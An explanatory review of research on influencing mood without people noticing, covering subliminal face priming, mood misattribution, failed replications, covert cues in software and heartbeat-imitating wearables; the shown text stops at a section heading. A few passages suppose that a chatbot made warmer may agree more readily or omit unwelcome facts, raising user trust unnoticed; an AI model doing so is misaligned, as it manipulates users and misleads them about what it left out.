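# Influencing mood without notice, from subliminal stimuli and wearables to AI assistants

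## What it means to be influenced without noticing

Unnoticed influence occurs when a person's feelings or judgments change and the person doesn't notice the cause, the change itself, or the reason someone set out to produce it. Psychologists have argued about it for more than a century, mostly over subliminal stimuli, which are images, sounds or touches that a person cannot consciously perceive even when trying to. Designers later built devices and software meant to calm people, or keep them working, without taking up their attention. The argument now extends to AI assistants that can adjust their tone to the user.

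A woman in a laboratory watches a screen that shows a smiling face for 4 milliseconds, followed immediately by a Chinese character, and then rates how much she likes the character. A man in another laboratory wears a wristband that buzzes like a slow heartbeat. The experimenter has told him that it measures his blood pressure. A student at home types a question to a chatbot whose developers recently made its replies warmer.

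The woman misses the stimulus, a face, so she can hardly notice its effect on her or wonder about its purpose. The man feels every buzz but has a false explanation for it, so he misses its purpose. He may well miss its effect too, because he doesn't expect a blood pressure monitor to soothe him. The student reads every word and perhaps notices the friendlier tone, but she may not notice that she has come to trust the answers more, or ask why the company wanted the tone to change.

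In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of what people can report about their own minds, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) distinguished two ways a person can miss an effect on themselves. They may not notice their response at all, or they may notice it but not connect it with its cause. The review drew on a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray, in which people afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to false feedback, a doctored signal that they took for their own heartbeat. The beat sped up at a slide that came before an electric shock and stayed level at pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats. Yet when they were asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no drop in fear.

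People can also miss a change in themselves because they forget their earlier state. Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions, which tends to shift people's opinions toward the position they argue. The students' views did shift, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new view as the old one.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behavior mostly consult a theory about what usually causes what, rather than observing the process. They get it right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A user who reports how a chatbot's tone affected them is therefore giving an opinion about the effects of tone, whether they say it made no difference or all the difference.

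*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes being unaware of an attempt at influence from being unaware of how it works or how it affects one's decisions. Its example is a Facebook make-up advertisement with two versions, a loud slogan for people whom software had classed as extroverts and a quiet one for everybody else. Anyone who sees an advertisement knows that somebody wants to sell something, but few would guess that the slogan depended on a prediction of their personality.

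Asking people whether they noticed something gives weak evidence, because cautious people say "no" when they half-saw it. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *On the other side of the mirror*, set out four conditions for a sound awareness test. It should take place at the same moment as the effect, concern the knowledge that could have produced the effect, detect that knowledge at least as well as the main measure does, and keep people from saying what they think the experimenter wants. These conditions conflict, because asking about a hidden picture on every trial makes people look for it. Mind Hacks' *problems with barghs definition of unconscious* (2014) adds that many experimenters have counted an influence as unconscious whenever nobody reported it at the time, which leads them to find unconscious influence too often.

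### Feelings and the instruments that measure them

These influences change affect, if they change anything. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers often use "affect" as an umbrella term for emotions and moods. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, described what underlies both as simply feeling good or bad, energized or enervated. The first scale, from unpleasant to pleasant, is called valence, and the second, from calm to excited, is called arousal. Contentment and elation have the same valence but different arousal, as do gloom and panic.

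Russell argued that many things inside and outside the body move these feelings, and that people have no direct access to the causal connections. A feeling that a person does not tie to any cause is a mood, and an emotional episode begins when the person ties it to something. An emotion is therefore about something, such as anger at a landlord, while a mood is a more general background state that typically lasts hours or days. If this is right, it is ordinary not to know why one feels as one does, and an outsider who wants to shift a mood unnoticed does not have to overcome a faculty that normally detects such influences.

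Researchers measure affect in several ways, each of which misses something. The most direct is a questionnaire. In the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard one, people rate on a four-point scale how well 20 short statements about feeling calm, tense or worried describe them right now, then rate another 20 for how they feel in general. Questionnaires can capture only what people are able and willing to report.

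Skin conductance can be measured without asking people how they feel. Electrodes on the fingers detect small changes in sweating, which increases with arousal. They do not detect valence, so a fright and a pleasant surprise can leave similar traces. Skin conductance can also differ from what people report. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to sit through a second round of painful shocks, giving some a good reason and others little more than the experimenter's curiosity. Those given the poor reason showed smaller skin responses and learned faster during the shocks, but did not rate them as significantly less painful. This could equally be a change in feeling that the people missed or a change in the body that never became a feeling, and the recordings alone are not enough to tell which.

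Software can estimate the mood of large numbers of people by counting the pleasant and unpleasant words in what they write. This method is easy to run on millions of posts, but it is crude. A simple count scores "not happy" as happy and misses sarcasm. It also measures what people choose to express, which may have little to do with how they feel, for example at a colleague's farewell party.

### How a stray feeling gets into a judgment

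In affective priming, a pleasant or unpleasant stimulus changes how people respond to whatever comes right after it. For example, people like a Chinese character better after a flash of a smile. Murphy and Zajonc (1993), in *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness*, proposed that a feeling triggered outside awareness is diffuse, meaning that the person cannot tell where it came from or what it belongs to, so it can affect their response to an unrelated object.

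A change in how people rate something does not prove that their feelings about it changed. In *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited*, Pillaud and Ric studied a common laboratory task in which people see a picture and then rate a separate target. They suspected that people simplify the task to a yes-or-no question, "is this pleasant?", and base their answer on the picture. In three preregistered experiments, they slightly altered the response options. The picture's usual effect on ratings disappeared in one experiment and reversed in the other two. If the picture had really changed how people felt about the target, the effect should not depend so much on how the answers are worded.

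Misattribution, a broader idea, means taking a feeling that has one cause as a reaction to something else. Its best-known demonstration is *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, which the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983. According to the rival theory at the time, sad people recall sad things and judge their lives by what they recall. Schwarz and Clore thought that people use the feeling itself, as if asking "how do I feel about this?", and stop using it once they attribute it to something irrelevant.

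To test this, they needed something that people could blame for their mood. Clore's basement laboratory had a small, dark, soundproofed room built for hearing experiments with monkeys, so the two men used that. They told some of their 61 students that others had felt tense and depressed in the room, told some that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. Each student then described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail and rated their life as a whole. Sad memories lowered the ratings, except among students who could blame the room for their mood. The sad event was just as fresh in those students' minds, so recall alone could not explain the difference.

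In the second experiment, interviewers pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 people at the University of Illinois on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The interviewers didn't mention the weather to some people, first asked others, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", and told a third group that the research was about weather and mood. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but only when the interviewer hadn't drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore recalled in *Mood as Information* (2003) that the interviewers never noticed the effect of the question and thought it obvious that people are happier when the sun shines.

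According to Schwarz and Clore's account, usually known as feelings-as-information, people assume by default that whatever comes to mind is relevant to what they are thinking about, and they doubt it only when something conspicuous prompts them to. A low mood can therefore affect how people judge their lives without their ever thinking "I feel low, so my life must be bad." Moods are especially likely to mislead people in this way because their source is seldom obvious. Anger has a clear target, so it may distort unrelated judgments most after it has faded into general irritation.

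In both experiments, naming a cause weakened the effect of bad moods but did not change the effect of good ones. Schwarz and Clore first supposed that sad moods need more explanation than happy ones, and later called their initial interpretation of how moods direct attention "off the mark".

### How large the weather effect was, and whether it lasted

An effect size puts a difference on a common scale. The usual one, *d*, divides the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. In the telephone study, the gap between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) calculated a standard deviation of about 1.69 from the published test statistics, so *d* = 1.7 ÷ 1.69, or about 1.0. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The average person in the higher group outscores about 84%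 of the lower group when *d* is 1.0, and about 58% when it is 0.2.

A *d* of 1.0 for an effect of rain ought to raise suspicion. Simonsohn points out that people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse differ by about 1.5 points on the same scale, which is less than the difference between sunny and rainy days in Illinois. Part of the problem is the small sample. If the 84 people were divided evenly over two kinds of weather and three kinds of question, each group had 14. With groups that small, an experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 1.1 or larger. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, the experimenter would need nearly 400 people per group. When a study this small does find an effect, its estimate is likely to be too high.

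Larger data sets have not shown the effect of weather on life satisfaction. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to 90,000 answers about life satisfaction in an Australian household survey and found practically no effect. Lucas and Lawless found none among a million Americans, even on days when the weather differed from that of the days before. The effect of weather on mood, the first step in the proposed explanation, is also weak. In the studies that Yarkoni (2015) collected in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, including one of 1,233 Germans, weather explained very little of people's day-to-day mood. However, *How weather conditions affect well-being* cites a German study by Kämpfer and Mutz in which people reported higher life satisfaction on sunny days.

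Defenders of the original study can say that it compared the first sunny days of spring with a run of rainy ones, and that most days in a survey are nothing like that. Simonsohn replies that the difference came from the rainy days, when people were less happy than usual, because they were no happier than usual in the spring sun. That might also explain the lopsided result, since a reminder of the weather cannot remove a lift in mood that was never there. Schwarz raised a better objection in correspondence with Simonsohn, which was that the 1983 study was about misattributed mood and the surveys did not measure mood. The surveys also left out the study's real test, which was to mention the weather to half the respondents. Simonsohn concludes that the weather claim fails but that the theory behind it may still be right.

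Other tests of the theory have had mixed results. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports that experimenters succeeded in putting people into good or bad moods, but that this barely changed their answers about working conditions, health and personality. There were hints of an effect on attitudes such as job satisfaction, where feelings-as-information would predict one, but the researchers ran so many tests that a few hints were likely to appear by chance. Moods can also shift judgments in the opposite direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people in a pleasant room rated their lives higher, but their own housing lower, than people in an unpleasant room did, presumably because they compared their housing with the room. It seems fair to accept that people sometimes mistake a mood for a reaction to something else, and to distrust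 claims to know in advance how much, or even in which direction, a given mood will change a given judgment.

### Changing how something comes across and changing what it says

Everything so far has concerned presentation, which is how something is said, including tone, warmth, choice of words, voice and pace. Content is what the speaker says or leaves out, including claims, advice and agreement. A doctor can change the presentation of a diagnosis by delivering it gently instead of curtly, but skipping the bad news to be gentle changes the content.

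People use the word "framing" for two practices, one that changes how information is presented and one that changes the information itself. A surgeon who says that 90 of 100 patients survive gives the same facts as one who says that 10 of 100 die, so only the presentation differs. A surgeon who talks at length about the survivors and never mentions the side effects changes the content, because the patient leaves with different information, even if every sentence was true. Real messages often do both. Bermúdez and colleagues quote a notice that Uber sent to drivers who were about to stop work: "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings". The wording presents going home as a loss of six dollars. The notice also emphasizes an arbitrary target and leaves out whether another hour of driving is worth the driver's time.

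The older experiments are informative largely because they held content constant. The Chinese character was the same after a smile as after a scowl, and the wristband involved no claims, so any difference in the outcome must come from the presentation or from chance. This separation is hard to keep with a language model because the same process generates the tone and the substance. A model that developers have made warmer may also agree more readily or omit an unwelcome fact.

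Writers on AI still borrow freely from the older work. In their 2026 ethical guidelines for AI agents that negotiate, Smolinski and colleagues warned of subliminal influence and cited a 1996 priming study by Bargh and colleagues. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) called the evidence they relied on surprisingly weak. But weak evidence for hidden stimuli gives us little reason to believe or doubt that a system that talks can influence people unnoticed. Pointing out the source of a mood may not work as well with AI, either. In 1983, a remark about the weather was enough to make people set their gloom aside when judging their lives, because the weather had no bearing on how well their lives were going. A user who learns that a chatbot's friendliness is a design choice can perhaps discount it in the same way, but this will not restore a fact that the chatbot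 left out. It is unclear whether evidence about altered presentation applies to a system that can alter both the presentation and the facts it includes.

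## Faces shown too briefly to see

In September 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary announced that he had raised sales at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, by flashing messages onto the screen during films. The messages told people to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola, and each lasted about a third of a millisecond. Vicary claimed that sales rose 18% for Coca-Cola and more than 50% for popcorn. He never released the data, and in 1962 he admitted to the trade paper *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little of it to mean anything.

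Psychologists who wanted better evidence often used faces. Murphy and Zajonc avoided emotional words in their 1993 experiments because people may have to work out what a word means before it can affect them, whereas people everywhere recognize a smile or a scowl.

### Smiles, scowls and Chinese characters

In their Study 1, 32 psychology students made 45 ratings of unfamiliar Chinese characters, from 1 (didn't like it at all) to 5 (liked it quite a bit). The students thought the study was about snap judgments. Nothing came before the character in five of the trials, and a random polygon came before it in twenty. The other twenty trials showed ten characters twice, once after a person smiling and once after the same person scowling. An attractive character or face could not bias the comparison between smiles and scowls, because each appeared in both conditions.

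Half the students saw each face for 4 milliseconds. The character then immediately replaced it for two seconds, so it was both the mask and what the students rated. The other half saw each face for one second and knew to rate only the character.

Students in the 4 ms group rated the characters 3.46 on average after smiles and 2.70 after scowls, compared with 3.06 after polygons or nothing. When each person gives both ratings, researchers often measure the effect with *d*z, the average change divided by the spread of the changes across people. The published test statistic was 4.87 with 16 students, so *d*z = 4.87 ÷ √16, or about 1.2, which is very large. In the group that saw the faces clearly, the averages were 3.02 after smiles and 3.28 after scowls, a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance.

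Nobody in the 4 ms group reported seeing a face. All 32 students then took an awareness test. In each of 12 trials, they watched a 4 ms face followed by a character, then guessed which of two faces shown side by side had been flashed. They got 5.78 right on average, and guessing alone would give 6.

However, the two faces in each pair always had the same expression. A student who had glimpsed only the teeth of a smiling face would have scored no better than chance, because both faces in the pair were smiling. The test measured whether students could recognize the person, but the expression was supposed to cause the effect, so the test fails one of Doyen and colleagues' conditions.

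Murphy and Zajonc ran Study 6, with 64 other students, to address this gap. When both faces in a pair had the same expression, the students averaged 5.47 correct guesses out of 12. When one face smiled and the other scowled, they averaged 7.19, or 60%, clearly better than chance. Whether the faces were of the same sex made no difference, although all the men had short hair and all the women had long hair. Murphy and Zajonc concluded that the flash produced a good or bad feeling, which guided the guess. The mask may also have failed to hide the smile completely. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the blog Replication Index, reports that he tried to hide smiling faces on a computer screen and could not stop people from detecting them. Study 6 therefore leaves it doubtful whether these faces were subliminal.

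Nobody asked the students in Study 1 how they felt, either, so the ratings cannot show whether the smile produced a feeling or only led them to give a higher score.

### Why a visible face should do less

The faces lost their effect when people could see them clearly. To explain this, Murphy and Zajonc proposed that in 4 milliseconds a person registers only that something is good or bad, while in a full second they also notice the hair, complexion and attractiveness of the face, which can cancel out the effect of the smile. They checked this afterwards by comparing the most and least attractive faces. Among students who saw the faces clearly, characters scored 3.25 after attractive people smiling and 2.77 after unattractive people scowling. Attractiveness made no difference for students who saw the faces for 4 ms.

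The students might also have resented an obvious attempt to sway their taste. Students in Study 2 therefore judged whether each character stood for something good or bad, a question that seemed to have a correct answer. The hidden faces again shifted the ratings (3.28 after smiles, 2.61 after scowls), but the visible ones did not (2.84 and 2.77).

The pattern reversed in three further experiments that used primes without emotion. Students saw a large or a small shape, then guessed whether a character stood for a large or a small object. Shapes shown for 4 ms had no effect, while shapes shown for a second moved the average from 3.05 to 4.01. Judgments of symmetry and masculinity showed the same pattern. Murphy and Zajonc concluded that people pick up whether something is good or bad before anything else about it.

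Kemps, Erauw and Vandierendonck (1996), three psychologists in Ghent, repeated the experiment in *The affective primacy hypothesis* with Korean characters and 40 students, ten for each of four durations. At 4 ms the characters scored practically the same after smiles (2.84) as after scowls (2.78). The difference became significant at 30 ms (3.11 and 2.80) and remained so at 100 ms (3.30 and 2.73) and at a full second (3.32 and 2.84). Pictures of everyday scenes, such as a baby or decayed teeth, needed at least 100 ms to have an effect. So the effect grew when people had more time to see the prime, the opposite of what Murphy and Zajonc reported. The groups were small, but an effect as large as the original would show up in a group of ten about nine times out of ten.

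Schimmack also examined the numbers in the 1993 paper. Study 1 compared smiles and scowls with each of the two control conditions, and all four comparisons were significant, with test statistics of 2.23, 2.31, 2.31 and 2.59 against a threshold of 2.13 for 16 people. Both control averages fell almost exactly halfway between the smile and scowl averages, and had they been a little higher or lower, some of the comparisons would not have been significant. In Study 2, with different students and a different question, the controls averaged 3.05 and 3.06. Schimmack thinks results this tidy point to selective reporting, but the inference is indirect. The four comparisons share data, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the main comparison between smiles and scowls was well above the threshold.

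Schimmack's stronger evidence comes from attempts to repeat the work. He ran several experiments modeled on Study 6, using pictures of beautiful beaches and dirty toilets, and people could not use their feelings to pick out the hidden picture. A reader of the blog reported at least five failed attempts at close replication and knew of no published success from outside Zajonc's laboratory. By Schimmack's account, Keith Payne also could not reproduce a key finding, but found that faces shown for a clearly visible 75 ms did shift ratings of Chinese characters. Payne's version became the Affect Misattribution Procedure, the task that Pillaud and Ric later questioned. A face can probably influence the rating of whatever follows it, but there is much less reason to believe that hiding the face strengthens the effect.

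### Did anyone's mood change?

The most direct evidence on mood comes from a study that used Chinese characters instead of faces. Many studies of "mere exposure" have found that people come to like things they encounter repeatedly, even dull ones. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), in *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, tested whether repetition also lifts mood in general. They flashed characters at 74 students for 5 ms each, with a mask of gray and white dots after every flash. Half the students got 25 different characters, and the other half got five characters, five times each. All the students then rated their mood, with no mention of the flashes.

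Students who had received the repeated characters chose a more smiling face to represent their mood (2.75 against 2.26 on a five-point scale) and rated themselves happier (3.67 against 3.21). They also rated themselves more upbeat, though that difference could have been due to chance. The published statistics give *d* values between about 0.4 and 0.6, a moderate effect. In a second experiment with 205 students, repetition raised the ratings of the repeated items, of similar new ones and even of unrelated shapes, as one would expect if a general good mood were affecting all the ratings.

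The mood experiment had no group that saw nothing, so the repeated characters may have improved people's mood or the 25 different ones may have worsened it. The second experiment did include such a group, whose low ratings suggest that repetition had a positive effect, but it measured liking, not mood. Neither experiment tested whether people were aware of the characters. Students rated their mood right after the flashes, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted until they left the room. Even the underlying effect on liking has not always appeared. In *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, Fox and Burns found no such effect in three experiments when people failed to recognize what they had seen.

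Repetition may work without being hidden. Monahan and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which smiling and angry faces had less effect once people could see them, while repeated characters raised liking just as much when visible. Their explanation is that people suspect that a face is meant to influence them but don't suspect this of repetition. If so, people can see a repeated stimulus clearly without noticing its effect on them.

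In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) studied what people did as well as how they felt. They asked 39 students how thirsty they were, then had them sort clearly visible, neutral faces into men and women. A happy, angry or neutral expression appeared for 16 ms just before each neutral face. After eight of these trials, the students rated their mood and poured themselves lemon-lime Kool-Aid from a pitcher, in varying order. A hidden scale recorded how much they poured and drank.

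Across all the students, the hidden expressions made no reliable difference to how much they drank. The difference was large among thirsty students, who drank an estimated 12 ml after angry faces, 29 ml after neutral ones and 46 ml after happy ones, according to the statistical model. Yet thirsty students reported no clear change in mood, and the slight trend was toward better moods after angry faces, the opposite of what would be expected.

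In a second experiment, 29 students took one sip and said what they would pay for a can. Thirsty students who answered at once offered 38 cents after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. The faces had no effect on the price among students who filled in a mood questionnaire first. That questionnaire listed 20 feelings, from "inspired" to "jittery", and the hidden faces did not reliably change any of them.

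Winkielman and colleagues took this as evidence of an emotion that changes behavior without the person feeling it. The faces may instead have briefly changed how readily people reached for something they already wanted, without causing any emotion. Both interpretations assume that the effect is real, and the samples were small. If the 39 students were spread evenly over the three expressions, each group had 13, and the result depends on how thirst varied within those groups. The researchers had predicted the role of thirst, which counts in their favor. But the study was too small to measure the effect on drinking precisely or to rule out a modest effect on mood. The effect did not last through the session, since later trials that swapped happy faces for angry ones, or the reverse, changed nothing.

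A later experiment, reported in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior* (Winkielman and Gogolushko, 2018), found that emotional pictures changed how much people drank but emotional words did not, even though people had rated the words as equally emotional. Pictures shown for 10 ms had as much effect as pictures shown for 200 ms, which is long enough for anyone to see them. Winkielman told Medical Xpress (2018) that it would take "stronger evidence" to claim the same for brief images in general.

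These experiments found a better mood after repeated characters and more drinking after hidden smiles. The hidden faces did not change people's reported mood in either of the 2005 experiments.

### Whether the brain needs to see a face to judge it

Most research on hidden stimuli measures how fast people press a button rather than their mood. A picture appears for a few hundredths of a second, a visible target follows, and the person sorts the target as quickly as possible, for example as pleasant or unpleasant. People tend to be faster, usually by milliseconds, when the hidden picture belongs to the same category as the target. This shows that they processed something about the hidden picture.

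Lähteenmäki and colleagues (2015) argued that even this requires awareness. They pointed out that an awareness test at the end of an experiment gives only an average across trials, so the effect could come entirely from the trials on which a person saw the picture. The researchers therefore asked people after every trial to rate how well they had seen the hidden picture, from 1 (nothing at all) to 4 (clearly). The picture had an effect only on trials rated 3 or 4.

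Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2025), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?*, thought the experiment was poorly designed to detect effects of unseen pictures. The hidden pictures lasted either 10 ms or 80 ms, compared with an average of 42 ms in 88 earlier studies. At 10 ms there may be too little to process, and at 80 ms people usually see the picture. The target also came 150 or 300 ms after the start of the hidden picture, although such effects fade quickly beyond 100 ms. In a reanalysis of the same data, the 10 ms pictures had no effect even on the few trials where people said they had seen them, so the length of the flash mattered as well as awareness. The ratings were also unreliable, since people claimed at least a glimpse between 24% and 59% of the time on trials with no picture.

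Wentura and colleagues also objected that the same pictures served as hidden primes and as visible targets. Someone who has just sorted a picture as pleasant may link it directly to the "pleasant" button, and a flash of it can then trigger the button press without any evaluation. They cite an experiment by Abrams and Greenwald in which people sorted words such as "humor" and "tulip" as pleasant. Afterwards, the hidden word "tumor" acted like a pleasant word, evidently because people had responded to letters from the practiced words rather than to its meaning.

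Their own four experiments used angry and sad faces, which avoids the telltale white teeth of a smile. The hidden faces belonged to different people from the targets, and appeared from the front while the targets appeared in profile. In the first two experiments, with 231 students in total, the hidden faces lasted 20, 40 or 60 ms, and about half the students rated visibility after each trial. Among those students, a matching 40 ms face sped up responses by about 16 ms on trials where they reported seeing nothing or only a glimpse. This contradicts Lähteenmäki, but at 60 ms, one analysis found an effect only on trials where people reported seeing more than a glimpse, as Lähteenmäki would expect. The students who gave no ratings, included to provide the standard result, showed no overall effect at 40 ms, with a positive effect in one experiment and a reversed effect in the other.

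The other two experiments used only 40 ms faces. In one, 86 people gave no ratings, and the effect appeared (*d*z = 0.34). The data were about ten times as probable with an effect as without one. People who did better at identifying hidden expressions in a later test did not show a larger effect. In the other, 122 people gave a rating after each trial, and the effect disappeared, even on trials where they said they had seen the face.

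If the effect came from conscious trials, as Lähteenmäki argued, those trials should still have shown it. Wentura and colleagues think that the ratings interfere, because a person who will have to describe the hidden face must look out for it and keep it in mind while sorting the target. In the first two experiments, average response times rose from 633 to 819 ms and from 694 to 1,021 ms when people also had to rate visibility. If the hidden face's influence fades within a fraction of a second, it may be gone before people respond. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a hidden "bread" helped people recognize the word "butter", but that effect also disappeared when the group added ratings.

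This is plausible, but it does not fit all the results. In the first two experiments, the 40 ms effect appeared only in the people who gave ratings. Wentura and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions led one group to start gathering evidence only after the hidden face had gone, which can reverse the effect, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data. People can probably register the expression on a face they cannot report seeing, though small changes in procedure seem able to make the evidence appear or disappear.

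### Emojis before words

Stoianov, Beyersmann and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of awareness on affective emoji priming in visual word recognition*, used stimuli closer to the text of a chat. They showed 24 people an emoji for a tenth of a second, then a string of letters, and asked whether the letters made an English word. The words were neutral and unrelated to the emojis, which people were told to ignore. People did slightly better, on a score combining speed and accuracy, after a positive emoji than after a neutral one, whether the emoji was a face or an object.

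The researchers then hid the emojis from 23 of the same people with a technique called continuous flash suppression. Each person looked through a mirror device that sent a different image to each eye. The stronger eye saw flickering patches of color, which usually kept the person from noticing the emoji shown to the other eye. Negative emojis now made people slightly worse at recognizing the words, and the benefit of positive emojis was no longer statistically reliable.

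Stoianov and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a positive emoji depends on awareness, while a negative emoji can interfere even when people are unaware of it. Their results support that contrast only weakly. The effect of positive emojis had a p-value of .020 when they were visible and .056 when they were hidden. Although only the first is below the conventional .05 threshold, this doesn't show that the two effects differ. The emojis also weren't always fully hidden. In the main task, people reported seeing something besides the flicker on about 20% of trials, most often when the face was negative. The researchers excluded those trials, but any in which someone partly saw a negative face and was reluctant to report it would have stayed in the data.

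The experiment measured how efficiently people recognized words and did not measure their mood. Also, an emoji in a chat is visible, usually relevant and often the point of the message. The first experiment is the better guide to such cases, and it found only a small gain in recognizing the next word.

### What happened when other laboratories tried

Experiments with hidden faces are part of a larger body of research on priming, much of which used stimuli that people could see. In 1979, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences and then read about a man named Donald, whose behavior could pass for hostile or merely firm. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. McCarthy and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, pooled new data on 5,610 people from 22 laboratories that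 followed an agreed protocol. They found a difference of 0.08 points. When people rated other ambiguous behavior, the difference was 0.08 points in the opposite direction.

There have been many similar failures. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of experiments in which a subtle cue supposedly changed how people think or act, such as by making them walk more slowly after reading words about old age. When an original author took part, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, with an average effect size (*d*) of 0.40. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams succeeded, and their average *d* was 0.002.

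One of the two main replies from defenders of priming is a meta-analysis of the published research by Dai and colleagues (2023), which concluded that priming is real even after statistical corrections for unreported failures. As Mac Giolla and colleagues point out, those corrections depend on how much selective reporting there was, which nobody knows. Schimmack estimates that it was extensive, because about 90% of the published results on implicit priming that he examined were significant, while his model implied that only 13% should have been.

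The other reply is that priming depends on the setting, so the effect may disappear in a different city, decade or group of students. This could be true and would explain why the original researchers get better results. But until somebody specifies the right setting and another team gets the effect there, nobody can tell whether the effect is delicate or nonexistent. The difference matters little for practical influence, because a method that fails when trained psychologists copy it step by step is unlikely to work on strangers at home.

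Psychologists seem to have reached that conclusion too. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the studies of priming with words about old age available in 2012 were compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to an enormous one, and priming theorists have since largely abandoned this research.

None of this refutes the button-press experiments, which compare hundreds of trials within each person and measure a response less than a second after the hidden picture. The hostile-sentence and old-age experiments usually gave each person one treatment and measured one outcome minutes later, in a different kind of task. But even if a hidden frown slows a button press by a few milliseconds, that is not evidence that it can worsen someone's mood for an afternoon.

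### Hidden cues in software

Some engineers have nevertheless tried to use hidden cues, mostly to help people remember or choose. In 2003 DeVaul, Pentland and Corey at the MIT Media Lab tested "memory glasses", a small display worn in front of the eye that flashed reminders too briefly to notice while the wearer tried to match names to faces. People remembered more with the hidden reminders than without them. Wrong reminders misled people when visible, but not when hidden. That would be useful in a memory aid, but it would make hidden cues harder to use for planting false ideas.

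Barral and colleagues (2014), in *Covert Persuasive Technologies*, tried to steer choices in a virtual kitchen by flashing a masked cue before people selected an object. The cue made a difference only when people chose in less than a second. This limit matches the laboratory work, in which the influence fades almost at once, and it rules out most decisions that a company or government would want to affect.

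Ordinary screens add to the difficulty because one that refreshes 60 times a second cannot show an image for less than about 17 ms. In 1993, Murphy and Zajonc used slide projectors and mechanical shutters to show faces for a quarter of that time. Faster screens exist, but the designer also needs a mask that fits the image, a viewer looking at the right spot, and control over the room's brightness. Stoianov and colleagues had all of this, along with a mirror device and a fixed head position, and people still noticed something on one trial in five.

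## Wearables that change how the wearer feels

A vibration on the wrist avoids most of the problems of a hidden image. It works in any light, needs no mask, reaches people who are looking at something else, and doesn't have to be hidden. Over the past decade, psychologists and engineers have used a much older idea to build wristbands and watches that imitate a slow heartbeat in the hope of calming the wearer, and a few that imitate a fast one.

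### How a false heartbeat could change a feeling

In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of half-dressed women and played them what he said was the sound of their own hearts. The sounds came from tapes, on which the beat sped up, slowed down or stayed level. The students found the pictures most arousing when they heard the beat speed up. The tapes had almost no effect on other students, who thought they were hearing meaningless noise. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies of this general kind, including Valins's.

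Valins was extending the two-factor theory of emotion, which Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer published in 1962. In this theory, the body becomes aroused first, and the person then looks around for something that explains the arousal (Jain, Haar Horowitz and colleagues, *Designing Interactions Beyond Conscious Control*, 2020). A pounding heart can become fear on a cliff path and attraction at a party. In some experiments, exercise raised people's heart rates and also made them more attracted to a stranger. Those people misattributed real arousal, but Valins suspected that a false report of arousal would work just as well. That may be too simple, because when Goldstein and colleagues repeated his experiment, the false heartbeats also changed the students' real heart rates.

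Later experiments mostly found that a speeding heartbeat makes pictures more exciting, and *Mapping the emotional homunculus with fMRI* (2024) reports that it also makes neutral faces look more emotional. The results conflict on whether people have to believe the heartbeat is their own. In a repeat by Stern and colleagues, men who knew the sounds had nothing to do with them still responded to the changes, provided the experimenter had asked them to pay attention. Hirschman and colleagues found no clear difference in ratings between men who thought the sounds were their own hearts and men who didn't.

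*Perception of arousal in social anxiety* (2008) describes an elaborate way to create the belief. Experimenters stuck a pad to the back of each person's neck and taped the vibration motor from a mobile phone to the person's chest. They said that the pad detected heart rate, blushing, sweating and trembling, but a computer set off the motor for five seconds about once a minute throughout an eight-minute conversation.

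A steady pulse might also change how the wearer feels without any false belief. The tempo of a song can alter a listener's breathing and heart rate, and the hearts of choir singers can speed up and slow down together. Researchers call this alignment with an outside rhythm entrainment. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017) proposed that entrainment explains the calming effect of a wristband they tested. If so, a slow pulse should calm wearers whatever they think it is.

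There are also two more ordinary explanations. Umair (2021) notes that devices that work by touch can distract the wearer, since a buzz gives an anxious person something else to notice. People may feel calmer because they expect the device to calm them, as with a placebo.

An experimenter can tell most of these explanations apart by changing the speed of the pulse and the story that goes with it:

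| Explanation | Slow pulse, described as the wearer's own | Same slow pulse, described as a meaningless buzz | Fast pulse, described as the wearer's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| False feedback | Calms | Does little or nothing | Excites |
| Entrainment | Calms | Calms | Excites |
| Distraction | Calms | Calms | Calms |

To test for an effect of expectation, researchers need to compare a working device with a dummy while telling people the same thing about what each will do. Few experiments have had enough groups to test more than one or two of these predictions.

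### The doppel wristband

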